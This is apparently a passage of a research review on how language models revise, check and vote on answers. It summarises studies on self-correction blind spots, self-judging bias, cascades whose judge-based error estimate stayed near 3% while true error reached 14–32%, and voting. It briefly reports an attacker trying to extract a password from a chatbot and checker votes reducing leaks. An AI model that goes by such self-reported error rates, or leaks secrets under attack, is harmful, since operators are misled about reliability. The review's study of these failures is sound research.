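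| 286 trivial questions | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| 1,313 school maths problems | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| 448 harder maths problems | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

Tsui calls the gap between the first two columns the self-correction blind spot. It is the fraction of accuracy lost when the error is moved from the user's message to the model's reply. The average over models and tests was 64.5%.

Han's paper on repeated checks presents the 64.5% as the share of a model's own errors that survive its self-check, but Tsui did not measure that. Tsui did not tell the models to check anything, and they left between 50% and 82% of the errors planted in their own replies uncorrected, depending on the test. The 64.5% therefore can't be used as a false-accept rate.

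Adding "Wait" reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%, without any retraining. "But" and "However" also worked, though less well. Tsui attributes the effect to the data from which chat models learn to answer. In five common training collections, the typical example contains no such words, because people write and prefer polished answers without visible corrections. Models therefore rarely produce "Wait" on their own after a mistake, but once the word is there, they are most likely to continue by rechecking the preceding text.

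A training experiment also supports this explanation. Tsui trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections. This reduced its blind spot by 76%, even though almost none of the examples were about maths and all the tests in the comparison were arithmetic, simple ordering or maths.

These results show that a model can repeat an error that it is able to correct. They don't show that adding "Wait" would improve a working system. Every answer in the experiment was wrong, so it couldn't test whether "Wait" also leads a model to change right answers.

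Planted errors may also be easier to correct than the ones a model makes itself. When Tsui took errors that three small models had made and presented them as the user's, the models corrected only 4% to 11% of them. Some of the errors came from olympiad problems that the models probably could not solve, but without those problems the share was still only 10% to 13%. Most errors by models of this size seem to come from a lack of knowledge or skill, which a prompt to reconsider doesn't supply.

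Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) report more optimistic results in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*. They planted errors in the step-by-step reasoning of several open models. The models, including some with no special training in long reasoning, often corrected the errors without being prompted to. These results may differ from Tsui's because an error in the middle of the reasoning leaves the model more room to correct it, while some of Tsui's errors were finished answers.

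### Large gains can hide large harm

Zhang's September 2026 study of 29 open models counts both the answers that revision corrected and those it made wrong. The models answered questions, then revised their answers, on GSM8K and two yes-or-no tests: BoolQ, which asks about a short passage, and Corr2Cause, which asks whether a set of correlations supports a claim about causes. Revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, but for only 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause. Twelve of the 20 losses on BoolQ were smaller than one percentage point.

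For some models, Zhang also gives the recovery and harm rates.

| Model and test | First answer right | Recovery rate | Harm rate | Revised answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | 43.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 79.5% | 48.1% | 4.2% | 86.1% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 85.8% | 20.7% | 1.4% | 87.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | 88.2% |

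The two Llama models corrected the same share of their wrong answers. The smaller one changed almost one in five of its right answers to wrong ones, but still gained 25.5 points because it started with only 230 right answers and corrected 381 wrong ones. It would have gained even if it had changed all 230 to wrong ones. The larger one lost 1.1 points, even though it changed only one in twenty of its right answers to wrong ones.

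The largest gain on GSM8K is probably due more to a weak first attempt than to self-correction. Llama-3.1-8B got only 17.4% of the problems right at first, which is strikingly low given that Llama 2 70B, an older but larger model, got 62% of a sample of the same problems right in the experiment by Huang and colleagues. The settings that Zhang could reconstruct had tight limits on the length of the answer. In about half of its first attempts, one reasoning model reached its limit before it had finished thinking. A second pass may then help simply by giving the model more room to work. Kamoi and colleagues warned about this kind of unfair starting point. Formatting errors may also explain some of the worst results, such as Devstral-2-123B's fall from 91.4% to 30.5% on BoolQ, because Zhang counts an answer in the wrong format as wrong.

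The wording of the request to revise also affects accuracy. Zhang gave 11 models five instructions for revising the same first answers to BoolQ questions. Average accuracy fell with all five, but it fell least with a neutral instruction to double-check the answer and keep it unless the passage contradicted it. With instructions that pushed harder for a change, models made more additional errors than additional corrections.

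Zhang also tried revising only some answers. A small statistical model used features of the first answer, such as the language model's confidence in it, to predict whether revision would help. On BoolQ, revising every answer lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while selective revision raised it to 86.0%. On Corr2Cause, however, revising every answer would have improved Qwen3-Coder-30B's score by 27.6 points, while selective revision produced no gain. These results are exploratory, because Zhang could not confirm for every model that the questions used to fit the predictor were separate from those used to test it.

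### Revising an answer or starting again

A model could score higher after revision simply because it gets a second attempt, even if it makes no use of the first. To test this, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, compared revision with answering the same question afresh. They ran five models ten times under each condition on 709 multiple-choice questions about mathematical reasoning. Four models showed no significant difference. The fifth, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got 80.9% right when it revised and 82.9% when it started again.

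Tao and colleagues write that no model gained significantly from revision on a test about the order of events, but their figures include one exception, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 54.8% with revision and 53.0% without. When the models guessed the star rating that went with a film review, revision moved the guesses of all five further from the true rating. Part of this loss of accuracy came from the prompt, which asked the model to agree or disagree with the earlier answer. A neutral prompt reduced the loss but did not eliminate it.

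The prompt also presented the earlier answer as another annotator's work. This did not produce a consistent gain here, although Tsui's results might suggest that it would make errors easier to correct.

The models did have some ability to detect their errors. On the mathematical questions, they changed wrong answers between 3 and 21 times as often as right ones. The identity shows why this may not be enough to improve accuracy. Suppose 80% of a model's first answers are right, so that they outnumber the wrong ones by four to one, and only a third of the wrong answers it changes become right. The model must then change wrong answers 12 times as often as right ones to keep its accuracy the same.

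To study repair separately from detection, Tao and colleagues told the models which of their answers were right and which were wrong. Each question had four options, so guessing randomly among the other three would have repaired a third of the errors. DeepSeek-R1 repaired 41% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37%, but Mistral Large and Llama-3.1-405B repaired only 17% each. The weaker models often stuck with the option they favoured even after being told it was wrong. They benefited mostly from being told which answers were right, because this almost completely stopped them from changing those answers to wrong ones.

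Human annotators working under the same conditions as the models improved from 83.0% to 88.0% on the mathematical questions. They changed fewer answers than the models did, and more of their changes were improvements. So a second look can help even without new evidence. A person can read the question more carefully the second time, and in principle a model can also do new work on it.

### Tasks whose answers are easy to verify

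Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, looked for tasks where a model's further work on its own answer improves it. Their clearest example is logical satisfiability, in which the model has to set each variable in a long formula to true or false so that all the formula's conditions hold. Finding such an assignment can be very hard, but checking one only requires going through the conditions in turn. All five models improved significantly on this task when they revised their answers.

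| Model | First answer right | Revised answer right |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2512 | 34.6% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% | 82.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% | 93.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.0% | 100% |

On average, revision removed about two thirds of the errors and rarely introduced new ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected 74% of its wrong answers and kept all its right ones. These large effects show that a model reviewing its own work does not always repeat its mistakes. However, a short program could also check these answers without error.

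The gains were smaller on other tasks. On the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 34.2% to 35.4%. Revision corrected 10.6% of all answers but changed 9.3% from right to wrong, which was more than a quarter of the answers that had been right. Many of these changes may be little more than new guesses.

To test whether ease of verification explains the difference, Stav and colleagues had two language models rate the tasks in BBEH, a collection of difficult reasoning problems. Tasks rated easier to verify tended to gain more (correlation 0.65), as did tasks that require more reasoning (0.54). These ratings depend on the two models' judgment. The study also has no comparison with a fresh second attempt, so some of the gains could come from the extra computation.

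Revision can make an answer worse when there is no clear standard of correctness. In the word game Codenames, one player gives a clue that should lead another to certain words. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue in about 99% of turns, and its score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. The other four models improved, two of them significantly.

The strongest model in the study, Gemini 3 Pro, improved on every task, but mostly by small amounts. On the BBEH tasks without multiple-choice answers, it rose from 80.9% to 82.3%. It made few errors at first and repaired only 9% of them, compared with 14% to 24% for the other models. This fits a result by Li, summarised in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026), that weaker models correct their own errors at a higher rate than stronger ones, whose remaining errors are harder to fix. The pattern depends on the task, though, because Gemini 3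 Pro repaired all of its errors in the logic problems.

### Training a model to correct itself

The experiments so far mostly use models that were not specially trained to revise a finished answer. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, first tried to teach this skill by showing a model examples of successful corrections. Some of the resulting models hardly changed their answers. Others learned to fix the errors in the examples, but not the different errors they made after training.

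Kumar and colleagues then developed SCoRe, a method that lets the model practise on its own errors. An automatic checker compares both of the model's attempts with the correct answer, but only during training. The first stage of training improves the second attempt while keeping the first close to what the original model would write. The second stage rewards both attempts, with a bonus for turning a wrong answer into a right one and a heavy penalty for the reverse. Without such measures, the model tends to learn to give its best answer first and then repeat it.

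The table shows the results for Gemini 1.5 Flash on maths problems and Gemini 1.0 Pro on programming problems. The recovery and harm rates are calculated from the published shares of answers that changed.

| Task and model | First answer right | Revised answer right | Recovery rate | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, before training | 52.6% | 41.4% | 9.7% | 30.0% |
| Maths, after training | 60.0% | 64.4% | 14.5% | 2.3% |
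| Programming, before training | 53.7% | 56.7% | 17.1% | 9.1% |
| Programming, after training | 52.4% | 64.6% | 31.9% | 5.7% |

In maths, revision lowered the model's score by 11.2 points before training and raised it by 4.4 points afterwards. More than 90% of this improvement came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. In programming, most of the improvement came from correcting more wrong answers.

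The maths comparison makes the original model look worse at revising than it needed to. The revision prompt suggested that the solution might contain an error because of a misunderstanding of the question. With the prompts from Self-Refine, the same untrained model lost only 1.0 point. A stricter comparison than the one between first and second answers uses a model that Kumar and colleagues trained only to give a good first answer. That model got 61.8% right on its first attempt, and SCoRe's revised answers were 2.6 points better, which is 13 problems in a test of 500. Revising lowered the first-answer model's score to 59.4%, so a model that is better at solving problems is not automatically better at revising its solutions.

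Zhang describes a 2025 method, S²R, that builds on this approach. It uses reinforcement learning to train a model to verify and correct its answers, rewarding intermediate steps as well as the final answer.

*Reasoning models* write out a long chain of thought before they answer, and training rewards them when the answer is right. They can therefore notice and correct an error before they give a first answer. Tsui found that such models have a small blind spot or none. After an error in its own reply, DeepSeek-V3 reached the right answer 57% of the time on average, while DeepSeek-R1, the corresponding reasoning model, did so 91% of the time. Adding "Wait" raised DeepSeek-V3 to 90%.

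A model that has already corrected what it can before answering has less to fix when asked to revise. In the experiment by Tao and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 got 95.4% of the mathematical questions right when it revised and 95.7% when it started afresh. GPT-5-mini fell from 96.8% to 96.4%, and GPT-5.2 from 84.2% to 83.1%. Zhang's five models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning all lost a little accuracy on BoolQ but gained on GSM8K, where limits on the length of their reasoning may have left errors that more time would have fixed. Comparing first and second answers understates how much reasoning models correct themselves, because it misses the corrections they make before the first answer.

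None of these experiments tested the leading models of late 2026. Zhang used only open models, Tsui relied mostly on open models without long reasoning, and SCoRe's results come from Gemini models released in 2023 and 2024. The most recent evidence on strong models is GPT-5.2's results on one test and Gemini 3 Pro's on a few. Newer models could have quite different recovery and harm rates, but the identity still applies to them, and when a model is already accurate, even a low harm rate can outweigh its repairs. If a model gets 97% of its first answers right and repairs 10% of its errors, revision lowers its accuracy once it spoils more than about 0.3% of the right answers, or about three answers on a test of 1,000 questions.

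## Experiments in which a model judges an answer

A model that revises its own answer can notice an error and still fail to fix it, so its final score doesn't show how well it checks. In other experiments, the model only judges whether an answer is right and doesn't change it. Counting these verdicts gives *a* and *t* directly. Researchers can also give the same wrong answer to several models and test whether the model that wrote it is the most likely to accept it.

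### Models that accept their own errors

Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Verification Mirage*, using questions about medical images, such as where an abnormality is or how many there are. Six small open models answered questions from five datasets. Each model then judged its own answers in a new conversation that included the image and the question but not the correct answer. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers.

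This figure alone doesn't show that a model is worse at detecting its own errors than those of other models. A lenient judge would accept most wrong answers from any model, and some generators may make errors that would convince any judge. To separate these explanations, Jin and colleagues used a *crossed design*, in which all six models judged the wrong answers of all six without being told which model had written them. They then used a statistical model of the 122,364 verdicts to estimate how lenient each judge was overall, how convincing each generator's errors were overall, and how much acceptance rose when a model judged its own answers.

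All six models were more likely to accept a wrong answer if they had written it themselves. The odds of acceptance were between 2.3 and 8.5 times as high. A judge that accepts 60% of comparable errors by other models would therefore accept between 78% and 93% of its own.

The models also favoured their own right answers, though less strongly. In a smaller test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, they accepted their own right answers 10.5 percentage points more often than other models' right answers, and their own wrong answers 17.6 points more often than other models' wrong answers. Much of the effect is therefore a general preference for their own answers, which raises both *t* and *a*. The extra preference for their own wrong answers was significant on average, but it came from three of the six models.

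A judge would show this pattern if it worked out the answer again and compared the two answers, because it would usually get the same answer as before, whether right or wrong.

### Solving the question again

Jin and colleagues tested this by having models answer the same questions again without seeing their earlier wrong answers. In 79.0% of cases (75.7% under stricter scoring), the new answer repeated the error or was compatible with it. Only 8.3% of the new answers were right, and the rest contained some other error.

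Solving these questions again is therefore a poor way to check an answer. When the models accepted any answer that matched their new one, they accepted about 90% of wrong answers, even more than when they judged the answer directly.

Access to the image didn't solve the problem either. Jin and colleagues replaced each image with the most similar other image in the same dataset and asked the models to judge the answers again. The models still accepted 66% of the wrong answers they had accepted before, and 70% of the right ones. Their verdicts depended somewhat on the image, but this barely helped them separate right answers from wrong ones.

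### A new conversation

Many developers have the model review its work in a new conversation, so that its earlier reasoning cannot influence the verdict. Two findings suggest this could help. Tsui found that models correct an error more often when it appears in the user's message than when it appears in their own reply. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that models rate their own earlier outputs more favourably than identical outputs attributed to other models.

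Labels alone can produce such a bias. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), all ten judges, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, gave texts higher ratings when a label named the judge as the author than when it named another model. Without labels, the judges' overall preference for their own texts disappeared once the analysis left out two judges that were poor at telling good texts from bad ones. The judges rated qualities such as originality, so the result doesn't contradict the medical study, where judges assessed whether answers were right. Hiding the author's name removes the bias it causes, but a model that misread an image when answering will probably misread it again when judging the answer.

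*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) compared the two kinds of review directly. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. The table gives the share of errors it found and the share of its complaints that matched a planted error.

| Review | Errors found | Complaints that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Same conversation, one review | 28.3% | 26.2% |
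| Same conversation, second review | 22.7% | 21.0% |
| New conversation, with the original instructions | 21.8% | 27.4% |
| New conversation, with only the finished text | 27.1% | 31.5% |

A review in a new conversation was significantly better than a second review in the old conversation, but not significantly better than a single review in the old conversation. Song first reported that it was better than both, then withdrew part of that claim after finding that the records of one run might not be the model's unedited output. The experiment is small, and because Song planted the errors, it doesn't test whether a new conversation helps a model find its own mistakes. The models that Jin and colleagues tested did judge their own mistakes in new conversations, and accepted most of them.

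### An easier question

Self-correction worked best on tasks such as logic problems, whose answers are much easier to check than to produce. But a model checking a claim about what an X-ray shows may have to interpret the X-ray again.

Jin and colleagues therefore developed a method that looks for an easier question. It rechecks only answers that the model has already accepted, and uses the same model throughout, in separate conversations:

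1. The model answers the original question again without seeing its first answer. If the two answers differ, it writes a neutral question about something visible that would distinguish them. If one answer places a shadow in the left lung and the other in the right, the question might be which side the shadow is on.
2. A fresh copy of the model sees only the image and this question, and writes down what it observes.
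3. Another copy gets the observation and both answers in random order, and decides which answer the observation supports. The system keeps its original acceptance only if this is the first answer.

The second answer therefore doesn't count as a vote. It only helps to decide what to look for.

Comparing *t* and *a* for each method using the published averages gives a slightly higher false-accept rate for direct judgment than the 71.0% above.

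| Check | Right answers accepted (*t*) | Wrong answers accepted (*a*) | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge the answer directly | 84% | 73% | 1.15 |
| Solve again and compare | 95% | 90% | 1.06 |
| Describe the image first, then judge | 74% | 59% | 1.26 |
| Find a visible difference and measure it | 62% | 40% | 1.57 |

The new method has the best likelihood ratio, but it rejects 38% of correct answers. The models initially got about 41% of the questions right. At that accuracy, judging answers directly would raise reliability to about 45%. The new method would raise it to about 52%, but it would reject half of all answers. On the hardest dataset, no method was much better than chance.

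Jin and colleagues also used the verdicts as feedback over five rounds of revision. With direct judgment, accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%, because wrong answers judged correct were kept and some right answers were changed. With the new method, accuracy ended at 41.3%. Better checking prevented the decline but brought almost no improvement, since a model told that its answer is wrong may still be unable to produce the right one.

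An earlier method, *SelfCheck* (Miao, Teh and Rainforth, 2023), also replaced a hard judgment with easier tasks. It used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to check maths solutions one step at a time. The model first identified what a step was meant to achieve and which earlier facts it needed. A separate call then carried out the step from those facts alone, without seeing the original, and a final call compared the two versions.

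On 100 maths questions, SelfCheck scored 66.7%, where the score is the average of the share of right solutions accepted and the share of wrong ones rejected. Asking GPT-3.5 to judge a whole solution scored 55.0%, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. Most of the improvement remained when the model picked out the purpose and relevant facts of each step and then judged the step without redoing it, which scored 63.1%. With only 100 questions, the remaining 3.6 points could be due to chance. Nie and colleagues' search for errors in proofs also has the model check one piece at a time.

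Some tasks are easy to check without any such preparation. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models on nine kinds of task. Checking improved reliability most on Sudoku, logical satisfiability and school maths. It helped less on questions about science, society and everyday knowledge, where checking an answer usually requires the same knowledge as giving one.

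### Evidence that settles the question

New evidence helps only if it is relevant to the error. In another experiment by Jin and colleagues, five models judged statements that placed a marked region in the left, right, upper or lower half of an image. Without extra information, the models judged correctly in 48% of attempts. They were correct in 57% when given the coordinate that settled the question, such as the horizontal position for left or right, and in 44% when given the other coordinate, which was accurate but irrelevant.

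These percentages count unusable replies as failures, but even when the model had the decisive number, only 60% of usable replies were correct. Models this weak at applying simple evidence may be a poor guide to how the leading models of 2026 check their work. Still, the result suggests why a longer prompt or an extra document may not improve a check.

### Stronger generators make less obvious errors

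To measure *a*, researchers have to know which answers are wrong, but models are most useful as judges where nobody has an answer key. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) therefore uses maths problems with known answers and hides those answers from the judge. The judge sees the problem and the generator's solution, and decides whether the solution is right. A program then compares the solution's final result with the known answer, so the researchers can count the judge's mistakes while it works under the same conditions as in a task without an answer key.

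The method has two limits. A model may be better or worse at judging maths than at judging other subjects, such as legal advice. Also, because only the final result counts, a solution that reaches the correct result by luck, despite faulty reasoning, is treated as correct. If the judge rejects that solution for its reasoning, the rejection is counted as a false reject.

Rajput and colleagues studied *cascades*, systems in which a cheap model answers every question and a judge decides which answers to replace with those of an expensive model. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as the judge throughout and varied the size of the cheap model. On school maths problems, the judge accepted 12% of the wrong answers from a model with 0.5 billion parameters and 55% of those from one with 14 billion. Above 7 billion, the differences were too small to distinguish from chance.

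Users of the stronger model can still see fewer errors, even though the judge catches a smaller share of them, because the model makes fewer to begin with. If a weak model is wrong 60% of the time and the judge accepts 12% of its errors, about 7% of all its answers are wrong and accepted. If a strong model is wrong 10% of the time and the judge accepts 55% of its errors, the figure is 5.5%.

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge each other's answers to questions in maths, general knowledge and reasoning. In maths, the judge Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a weak generator, but 83% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The study largely ruled out harder problems as the reason for this gap by measuring false accepts only on problems that every generator got wrong at least once. When *a* is 83%, the likelihood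 ratio can't exceed 1.2, even if the judge accepts every right answer.

Zhou and colleagues found that weak models often contradict themselves or make other visible errors, while strong models are more likely to make one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it.

The judges rejected more right answers on harder problems, but difficulty had little consistent effect on how many wrong answers they accepted. Judges often solved the problem themselves and compared the results. On hard problems, 39% of false rejects involved a mistake in the judge's own solution.

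### A different judge

If a model repeats its own errors when it checks its answers, a different model may be a better judge. Lu and colleagues compared models that judged their own answers, those of other models in the same family, and those of other families. Reliability improved most when models judged other families and least when they judged themselves. Judges also accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions more closely resembled their own.

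Part of this advantage may come from differences in the generators' strength rather than from family. When one of the strongest models judges itself, it faces a strong generator's errors, while the average for other families includes many weaker generators, whose errors are easier to spot. The crossed design in the medical study allows for such differences, and judges there still preferred their own errors. Both explanations are therefore probably partly right. Models have more trouble detecting their own errors, and any judge has more trouble detecting the errors of a strong model.

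Strong models may also gain little from a separate self-check because they have already checked their work while writing the solution. Lu and colleagues searched the models' solutions for phrases such as "let me check". These phrases appeared in 96% of solutions by Qwen3 models and 73% of those by DeepSeek models, and both groups gained almost nothing from judging their own answers. The phrases appeared in only 1–2% of solutions by Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models, which gained more.

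A weaker model can sometimes check answers better than the model that wrote them. Miao and colleagues had GPT-4 write two solutions to each problem and used SelfCheck to choose between them. On school maths problems, accuracy was 88.1% with GPT-3.5 as the checker and 86.9% with GPT-4 checking itself, but on competition problems GPT-4 was the better checker, with 51.3% against 48.9% for GPT-3.5. A weaker model may not share the generator's mistakes, but it must understand the problem well enough to check the answer.

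A stronger judge made a much larger difference in the study by Rajput and colleagues. The generator got 39% of the hard competition problems wrong. As judges, GPT-4o-mini accepted 42% of these wrong answers, GPT-4.1 about 5%, and GPT-5-mini about 9%. But GPT-4.1 rejected 46% of all answers, so the cascade had to use the expensive model for almost half of the questions and loses much of the saving it was meant to provide.

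Most of that cost came from the cheap model's errors, not from an overcautious judge. In the test of 200 questions, GPT-4.1 rejected about 92 answers, of which about 74 were wrong and 18 right. Even a perfect judge would have rejected the 78 wrong answers. Checking with GPT-4.1 raised the share of accepted answers that were right from 61% to about 96%. Zhou and colleagues got a less favourable result with a strong generator, where replacing a small judge, Qwen2.5-7B, with GPT-4o helped very little.

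### An error estimate that stayed near 3%

An error rate estimated from the judge's verdicts leaves out the errors that the judge accepts. Rajput and colleagues showed this with a cascade that was supposed to improve itself. After each round, they trained the cheap model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the expensive model's answers to the questions that the judge, GPT-4o-mini, decided Qwen had failed.

The training made the cheap model worse. Across the rounds, between 14% and 32% of the answers users received were wrong, but the system's own estimate, which came from the same judge, stayed near 3%. The estimate was misleading even without training, when the true error was about 13%. The decline was measured in a single training run and might follow a different course in another, but the gap between 3% and the true figures is far too large to be due to chance.

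To discover such a gap, an operator needs information that doesn't come from the judge. For example, the operator can mix questions with known answers into the system's normal work, or have people check a random sample of accepted answers.

### Asking the same judge several times

Having one model judge an answer several times adds little if it accepts the same errors each time. But repetition can help a great deal when the model's mistaken approvals are mostly random, as Watts and Sokol found in two small experiments. In both, the system released an answer only if at least four of six copies of a checker approved it.

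In one experiment, a user insisted on a wrong answer to a maths problem that GPT-4o-mini could normally solve. The model then produced a wrong answer 62% of the time. A single checker accepted 73% of right answers and 21% of wrong ones. With six checkers, the share of accepted answers that were wrong fell to 15.6%, at 6.6 times the cost of a single unchecked answer. In the other experiment, an attacker tried to make a customer service bot based on GPT-3.5 reveal a password. The bot revealed it in 22% of unchecked replies and 3.2% of replies that passed the vote.

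The checkers in the maths experiment used the same model as the generator, but they saw only the problem and the final answer, not the user's insistence. That insistence had caused the error, so a fresh context should help. In the medical study, by contrast, the models made their mistakes by misreading the image.

Watts and Sokol prove that adding more checkers can make failures as rare as the operator wants, provided that some good answer has a higher chance of approval than every bad one. They estimate that reducing failures to one in a trillion would cost 109 times as much as an unchecked answer in the maths experiment and 160 times as much in the password experiment. These estimates come from at most 100 sample responses per task, too few to rule out a rare bad response that the checkers tend to miss.

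### Models that check mathematical proofs

Proofs written in ordinary mathematical language are hard to judge, because a single unjustified step makes a proof invalid and there is no final number to compare. In *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), three leading models of the time, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, attempted problems from recent mathematical olympiads. Most of the problems required open-ended answers such as proofs. Human experts spent more than 500 hours marking each step of 200 solutions, and 29 models then tried to reproduce the experts' marks.

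GPT-5 did best, averaging 89.7% across the share of sound solutions it accepted and the share of flawed ones it rejected. Its scores imply a likelihood ratio of at least 6, so its approval was strong evidence that a solution was sound. Weaker judges marked almost every step as correct. GPT-4.1's scores, for example, imply that it accepted 98% of the sound solutions and 80% of the flawed ones.

The same GPT-4.1 accepted only about 5% of wrong answers in the cascade study, where it judged a small model's answers to competition problems. Here it judged frontier models' solutions to olympiad problems. An operator who relied on the 5% figure for this harder job would have underestimated the false-accept rate by a factor of 16.

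In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared frontier models' grades with experts' grades for solutions to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Their method, which treats each possible grade as an option to test, reduced grading error by 14% compared with the best earlier grader.

Developers can also train a model to check proofs. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) starts from the observation that models were no better at checking proofs than at writing them. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a verifier to find flaws and used its verdicts to train a proof generator. It also taught the generator to judge proofs as the verifier does, so that the generator could revise its own work until it found no more flaws it could fix. The resulting model reached gold-medal level on problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. This result shows that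 the same network can write and check proofs and still solve very hard problems, but not how much of its performance came from the self-checks and how much from better first attempts.

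## Experiments with votes among answers and among models

A model that judges an answer has to recognise whether the answer is right. Voting doesn't require this, because the system only compares answers, whether from one model or several.

### Asking one model several times

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced *self-consistency*, now the standard way of voting with a single model. The model works through a question several times, with some randomness to vary its reasoning, and the system returns the most frequent final answer. The method needs no extra training or second model, and it improved accuracy for all four models in the original experiments. Google later used votes among 32 answers to get a record score for its Gemini Ultra model on MMLU, a broad collection of multiple-choice exam questions, according to *Are More LM Calls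 All You Need?* (Chen, Davis and colleagues, 2024).

Chen and colleagues also found that more votes can make the result worse. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 answer school physics questions and decide whether the evidence supported each of 500 claims. On both tasks, accuracy first rose with the number of votes and then fell. A large vote almost always picks the verdict the model gives most often. For one claim, that was the right verdict, which the model gave 67% of the time. For another, it was a wrong verdict, which the model gave 56% of the time, compared with 34% for the right one.

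Suppose 60% of a set of yes-or-no questions are easy, and each attempt at one has an 80% chance of being right. The other 40% are hard, and each attempt at one has only a 40% chance.

| Votes | Easy questions right | Hard questions right | All questions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 40% | 64% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 35.2% | 67.8% |
| 7 | 96.7% | 29.0% | 69.6% |
| 21 | 99.9% | 17.4% | 66.9% |
| 101 | practically 100% | 2% | 60.8% |
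| Unlimited | 100% | 0% | 60% |

A further pair of votes can overturn only a one-vote majority. As votes are added, such majorities quickly become rare on the easy questions but remain fairly common on the hard ones, where the attempts are more evenly split. Going from one vote to three gains three times as much on the easy questions as it loses on the hard ones. With each further pair of votes, this ratio falls by a third, from 3 to 2, then 1.33, then 0.89. The eighth and ninth votes therefore lose more than they gain, so seven votes are best. A formula by Chen and colleagues for the best number of votes gives 7.4 here.

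Average accuracy alone does not show whether voting will help, because the effect also depends on the mixture of questions. In *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?*, Liu (2026) constructs five sets of yes-or-no questions on which a single answer is right 75% of the time. As the number of votes grows, accuracy stays the same on one set, falls on another and rises slowly on a third. On the other two it changes direction, and on one of these it falls at first but later rises above its starting value.

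A second answer to each question provides much more information. In *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026), Liu proposes asking a model each question twice, using questions with known answers. A vote of three is certain to be more accurate than a single answer if pairs with exactly one right answer are more than twice as common as pairs with two wrong ones. In the example above, the model gives one right and one wrong answer 38.4% of the time and two wrong answers 16.8% of the time, so a vote of three would be more accurate.

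Liu's formulas also give limits on how much voting can change accuracy. In the example, accuracy would be between 65.3% and 71.7% with three votes, and between 34% and 100% with unlimited votes. Two answers per question are enough to decide whether to use three votes, but not whether to use a hundred. Sampling error widens these ranges when the test set is small.

Voting can also raise average accuracy while making most questions worse. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested two small models on 198 graduate-level science problems. Voting made a right answer less likely on 57% of the problems for a Qwen model and 66% for a Llama model. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because a few problems gained as much as 70 percentage points. Accuracy would fall for an operator whose users mostly ask the kinds of questions that voting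 makes worse.

Most of the harm from voting occurs when no answer has much support. In *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (2026), small models answered each question five times. In 80–90% of the cases where voting gave a wrong answer but a single attempt would have been right, the winning answer had at most two of the five votes. The right answer was often among the five but lost. A system could avoid most of this harm by ignoring winners with fewer than three votes, but for the Qwen model in the study, that would mean ignoring the vote on 72% of questions.

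Recent models may gain little from small votes. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) tested four of them, including Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, on questions about legal documents. On 30 questions, a vote among three answers to an identical prompt changed accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points. Varying the prompts raised accuracy by 0.2 to 1.1 points on those questions, but on 93 others one model lost 1.0 point and another gained 0.4. These effects are small and uncertain, and voting took three times as many calls as a single answer.

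### Errors that a model repeats

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) counted the systematic errors that voting cannot correct. For each question, they had a model generate one answer without randomness and 15 with it. If all 16 answers meant the same thing and were wrong, they called this a *self-consistent error*.

They tested nine models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, on science and trivia questions. The larger models made far fewer errors that varied between attempts, but about as many self-consistent errors as the smaller models, or slightly more. Voting can therefore correct a smaller share of the larger models' errors.

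This seems to conflict with the Anthropic study in which more capable models failed less predictably on hard tasks. The different tasks may explain the conflict. A short factual question leaves little room for variation if the model has learned the wrong fact, whereas a long task gives it many chances to go wrong in different ways. The 15 attempts also used only moderate randomness, and more randomness would probably have made some of the repeated errors vary.

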